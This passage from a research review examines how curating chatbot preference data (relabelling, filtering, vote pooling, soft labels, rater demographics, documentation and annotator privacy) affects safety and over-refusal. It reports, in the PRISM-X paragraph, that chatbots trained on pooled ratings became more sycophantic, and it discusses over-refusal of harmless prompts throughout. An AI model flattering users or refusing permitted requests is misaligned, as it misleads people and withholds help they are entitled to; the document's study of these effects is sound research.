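The evidence is strongest for changing the labels. In Kim and colleagues' DPO runs on PKU-SafeRLHF, ranking responses by harmlessness instead of helpfulness made the chatbot far safer and only slightly more likely to refuse safe prompts. The dataset and training method stayed the same, so the difference comes from which response in each pair was labelled as chosen. This is closer to a controlled test of relabelling than anything in the larger curation projects, although the new labels applied a different standard rather than correcting mistakes.

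The evidence for removing pairs is weaker. Kim and colleagues dropped every pair with an unsafe chosen response, but this helped much less than changing the ordering. Razin and colleagues' filter raised refusal rates, but it selected pairs by how similar the two responses were, not by whether the labels were right. There is no comparable evidence that filtering for general quality, as was done for UltraMix, improves safety.

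Adding pairs has most clearly helped reduce over-refusal. For example, OpenAI added stock refusals as bad responses to the harmless prompts in its human safety data. Filtering the data or reversing its labels could not have produced this comparison for prompts whose existing responses included no refusal.

The evidence on rebalancing topics is less direct. To reduce exaggerated caution, Anthropic used more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning but did not change the preference pairs. UltraMix shows that restoring neglected topics can improve general ability. A comparable test for safety would keep the total number of pairs fixed, vary the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, and measure how often the trained chatbot complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones.

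## What is lost when preference data are curated?

Correcting labels can make a chatbot safer, but most curation also throws information away. A team may merge several people's votes into one label, drop the pairs they disagreed on, or copy only the text of the responses. It usually can't undo this unless it kept the original records.

Suppose 62.5% of raters belong to a group that prefers response A by 90 to 10, and the rest belong to a group that prefers B by 90 to 10. The pooled vote is 60 to 40 for A:

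$$0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.1 = 0.60.$$

In the pooled data, 60% of people prefer response A, which looks like a mild preference although both groups have strong ones. The two responses' Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.20 within each group, in opposite directions, but by only 0.41 in the pooled data. A chatbot that always gives A pleases 60% of people, while one that gave each group its preferred response would please 90%.

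The overall agreement rate doesn't show the split between groups. Two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time, the same as if every rater had a 60% chance of choosing A. Two raters from the same group agree 82% of the time and two from different groups 18%, but calculating those figures requires a record of who cast each vote.

Pooling also hides how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons in effect uses a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In one of its examples, a minority of low-income students care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. If mentioning the grants lowers satisfaction by one unit for 80% of students and raises it by ten units for the other 20%, the average student gains 1.2 units, but the vote is 80 to 20 against mentioning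 them. A safety warning that matters enormously to a few people could be outvoted in the same way.

### Datasets that record who judged what

A few datasets keep individual judgments together with details about the people who made them. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's collection of safety ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents individual preferences collected from around the world. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

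| | DICES | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 in India and the US, and 123 more in the US | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Material | 990 and 350 conversations | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | 233,319 comparisons |
| Judgment | Safe, unsafe or unsure, on several kinds of harm | A score from 1 to 100 for each response | The best of four responses |
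| People per item | 60–70 in the larger set, 123 in the smaller | One | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |

For the DICES dataset, people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and raters judged its last reply. In the smaller set, every rater judged all 350 conversations, so researchers can compare how groups of raters judged the same material. Google's safety experts also judged these conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts saw a danger and the majority didn't, and in 4% the reverse was true. A file with only the majority label would list those 30% as safe and leave out the disagreement.

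Removing unreliable raters also changed whose views the dataset represented. The researchers dropped 19 of the 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Judging from the gender counts before and after, 14 of those dropped were men and five were women, so the pool went from evenly split to 55% women. That shift could be chance, but nobody could have noticed it if the dataset had not recorded raters' gender.

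Toxicity ratings can differ by the rater's gender. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated responses to prompts about gender. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, but political views and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. Demographic groups differ less on some other questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between possible actions in everyday scenarios, and their tendencies were similar across every demographic group recorded.

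In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, often about their values or a controversial topic, and rated up to four responses with a slider. Their favourite models depended partly on where they lived. One Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional shifts may be noise.

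No model suited most people. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of its comparisons with other models. Letting 100 white participants choose a single model for everyone worked better for the US sample as a whole than letting 100 representative participants choose, but it left non-white participants worse off, which an average score would not have shown.

**Community Alignment.** PRISM has one rater per prompt, so it can't show how a second person would have judged the same responses. In Community Alignment, more than one person judged the same responses for 2,582 prompts. About two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them.

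*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants to try four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. Training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings raised the scores participants gave by 4.3 points out of 100, and also training on each person's own ratings brought the gain to 5.8 points. About three quarters of the gain didn't depend on knowing who had given which rating, which supports pooling diverse data. But both trained versions were also more sycophantic, and participants rated how much they liked a conversation, not whether it was safe.

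The same experiment shows how hard it is to infer the preferences of people missing from the data. Given each participant's profile and the four finished conversations, GPT-4o correctly identified the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) is based on a long-running international survey of values instead of chatbot ratings. Language models turned the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs. In a test with five countries, a classifier identified a person's country from the pairs 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the survey answers, so the pairs kept most of the national differences. However, the people surveyed never saw the responses in these pairs. A language model inferred which response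 each person would prefer, and *PRISM-X* found such inferences unreliable for individuals.

### Majority votes, consensus filters and soft labels

Most datasets turn several judgments into one hard label, usually by majority vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* explains that a soft label instead stores the share of raters who chose each answer. A consensus filter keeps only the items on which all raters agree. If 40% of people would judge a reply unsafe and three people chosen at random label it, a majority vote has about a 65% chance of labeling it safe, and a consensus filter has a 72% chance of discarding it.

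| Method | Result for this reply |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Safe" 65% of the time and "unsafe" 35% |
| Consensus filter | Removed 72% of the time, and usually labelled "safe" if kept |
| Soft label | 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% unsafe, depending on who voted |

With 101 raters, the majority label would be "safe" 98% of the time. Adding raters makes the label more stable, but it also makes it more certain that the label will leave out the view of the 40% who disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found signs that majority labels make a hate-speech classifier overconfident on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The paper covers one dataset and presents the same effect in reward models only as a hypothesis.

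For a preference pair, let $q$ be the share of people who chose the first response and $g$ its lead in score. The soft-label loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(g) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest when $g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A 60% share gives a lead of 0.41. A majority vote sets $q$ to 1, and the loss then keeps falling however large the lead becomes. The soft label is the more honest summary, but it gives the same 0.41 for the two opposed groups as for a population of mildly interested people.

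Building a soft label can discard further details. In MultiPref, annotators could call a response slightly or clearly better, or declare a tie. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts these votes into soft labels by counting slight and clear preferences equally and splitting each tie evenly between the two responses. With four annotators, the label is 50% if one clearly prefers A, another slightly prefers B and two see a tie, but also if all four see a tie.

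A soft label based on three votes is also a rough estimate. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that when each item had few votes, a model learned better from individual votes, shown one at a time, than from vote shares. With many votes, the two worked equally well. They tested this on image labels, but raw vote counts are easy to keep and worth keeping.

Ali and colleagues trained seven models on differently processed versions of their toxicity ratings to compare ways of handling disagreement among raters. About three people had rated each response on a five-point scale.

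| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First person's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings (second row) also hides disagreement, and it worked about as well as keeping them all. The gain may come from using everyone's ratings and how strongly they felt, rather than from preserving dissent. The result in the last row may mostly reflect a lack of data, since people gave identical ratings to only about 15% of responses, which would leave roughly 260 of the 1,761.

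Another option is to have the reward model predict disagreement. Zhang and colleagues, who studied diverging preferences, trained one that outputs an average score and a spread for each response. Training it required several votes per pair. It predicted people's choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model. Given one disputed and one undisputed MultiPref pair, it identified the disputed pair only about 62% of the time, while the ordinary model did slightly worse than chance.

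### Do filters remove the hard cases?

Filtering for rater agreement removes disputed items by design. Three raters will be unanimous 86% of the time if 95% of people agree on whether a reply is safe, but only 28% of the time if 60% agree. The filtered dataset will therefore contain many clear cases, such as bomb recipes and pancake recipes, and few borderline ones.

Refusals are often among the disputed cases. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts disagreement to find the 50 most divisive prompts in a chatbot benchmark. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to refuse. The benchmark's AI judge preferred the compliant response every time, so Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general tests. Applying the same filter to training data would remove many of the examples that could teach a model when to refuse.

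How much is lost by removing disputed pairs depends on the prompts. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the most disputed pairs, which reduced the dataset from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000. Refusals caused few of the disagreements, so the dataset probably lost little safety content.

Curation can also leave fewer examples on sensitive subjects, as it did with the HH-RLHF pairs that contained identity terms and with the self-harm prompts that Lyu and Rahmani's model failed to label.

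However, the first Skywork reward model improved on safety even though the team had dropped the adversarial pairs that an earlier version misjudged. Many of the discarded pairs may have been mislabeled. A proper test would train two chatbots on equal numbers of pairs, one set with disputed pairs and one without, and compare their answers to borderline requests. None of the curation experiments described so far did this.

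### A pair without its context

In another invented record, the user's last message is "Is it too soon for another tablet?" The chosen reply is "Please check with a pharmacist first", and the rejected one is "Six hours is usually long enough". In a two-column copy that keeps only the last turn, the chosen reply looks overcautious. A later user of the data who wanted to reduce over-refusal might well swap the two labels.

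| Missing detail | In the full record | What a later user may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | "My six-year-old has a fever" | An adult is asking about herself |
| Annotator instructions | Pick the safer reply, even if it is less helpful | The annotator thought it the better reply overall |
| Policy in force | No advice on doses for children | The label reflects public opinion, not a company rule |
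| Date | March 2024 | The policy and the medical advice are current |
| Models | Two models, both told to be brief | People like short answers |
| Votes | Two of three | Everyone agreed |

Real datasets carry the same risks. PRISM instructed all 21 models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. Someone who saw only the text could mistake the short answers for the models' natural style. Converting PRISM's scores to pairs also discards the scores themselves, so a winner that scored 12 looks the same as one that scored 95.

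Leaving a field out of a dataset can affect later research. *MixDPO* (2026) compares datasets with varied and uniform preferences, and treats HH-RLHF as relatively uniform because it has no demographic information. The workers may have disagreed a great deal, but researchers can't tell from the released files.

Good documentation prevents most of these mistakes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the main decisions that developers make: whom to recruit, what to tell them, how to check their work and how to combine their judgments. It finds that technical reports often give the reasons only partly or not at all. For someone who receives a copied file, the most useful items would be:

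- what "chosen" means, with the full annotator instructions and the version of the policy
- the collection dates, the models, and any instructions given to those models
- how the team combined votes, and how many records each filter removed
- an identifier that links every row to its original record

The identifier takes up almost no space, and anyone with access to the source can use it to recover the rest.

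*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes Croissant-RAI, a format that puts information about a dataset in standard fields that software can read. One field covers annotator demographics, and DICES serves as a worked example. A description of the whole file can't show who judged a particular pair, so it can supplement row-level records but not replace them.

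### Raw data embody choices too

A dataset that kept every vote would still not be neutral, because somebody chose the workers, the prompts, the instructions and the responses on offer. For example, Anthropic preferred workers who wrote well, and this shaped HH-RLHF before anyone filtered the comparisons.

The choice of which responses people compare can matter most. For Community Alignment, Meta's researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, showing them responses that expressed different values. A grieving user, for example, might prefer a religious reply or a secular one. People's choices varied widely, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of their preferences. When an ordinary model wrote four responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this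 to 60%.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested what models could learn from each kind of response. They had an AI judge label PRISM's prompts according to a chosen set of values, such as traditional ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary responses barely moved the models towards those values. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses beat the originals roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge did the labelling and the grading, so these win rates may be too high. Whatever the true rates, people can only vote for responses they are shown, so later analysis of the raw votes can't reveal that they wanted one that wasn't offered.

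An advantage of explicit criteria is that outsiders can read them and object. Anyone who disagrees with PKU-SafeRLHF's rule on unauthorised protests can find it and change the labels. HH-RLHF's workers presumably had views on protest too, but they didn't leave a written rule that others could dispute.

The expert ratings in DICES are another argument for using stated standards. The experts, who write Google's rater guidelines, flagged many conversations that most crowd raters judged safe. Some of those flags may reflect company policy more than danger, since the questions also covered political controversy and brand endorsements. But labeling by the crowd's majority vote would have produced a more permissive dataset.

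### The privacy of annotators and users

Details about annotators also make them easier to identify. The smaller DICES set lists each rater's gender, ethnic group and age group under an anonymous number. Two genders, five ethnic groups and three age groups make 30 combinations, with an average of three to four of the 104 remaining raters in each. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could narrow the raters down to a few people and read how each had judged conversations about race and politics.

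DICES raters signed a consent form that allowed Google to publish their annotations without their names, and they could decline to answer any demographic question. The survey also included questions about sexual orientation and disability, but the dataset's main description doesn't list either among the released fields.

PRISM's records are more revealing because they include participants' religion, their personal values in their own words, and whole conversations about subjects such as abortion. The researchers replaced names with codes, checked the text for personal information and banned attempts to identify anyone. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that risks remain. *PRISM-X* could link returning participants to their old profiles only because someone had kept a way to trace the codes back to people.

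The case for withholding details is stronger when the data come from users of a commercial chatbot. These users may mention an illness or a failing marriage, then give a response a thumbs-up, without having seen a research consent form.

Instead of the full data, a developer can publish vote counts for broad groups, with very small groups merged. These counts would show the 90-to-10 split at the start of this section without exposing any individual. SPICA, a dataset listed in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), works at the level of broad groups, with four US groups defined by political party and religious attendance. However, nobody can later use such data to look for a split along lines the developer didn't choose, such as between nurses and everyone else.

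Privacy is a much weaker reason for leaving out the annotator instructions, the policy, the model names or the month of collection, because none of these identifies the annotator.
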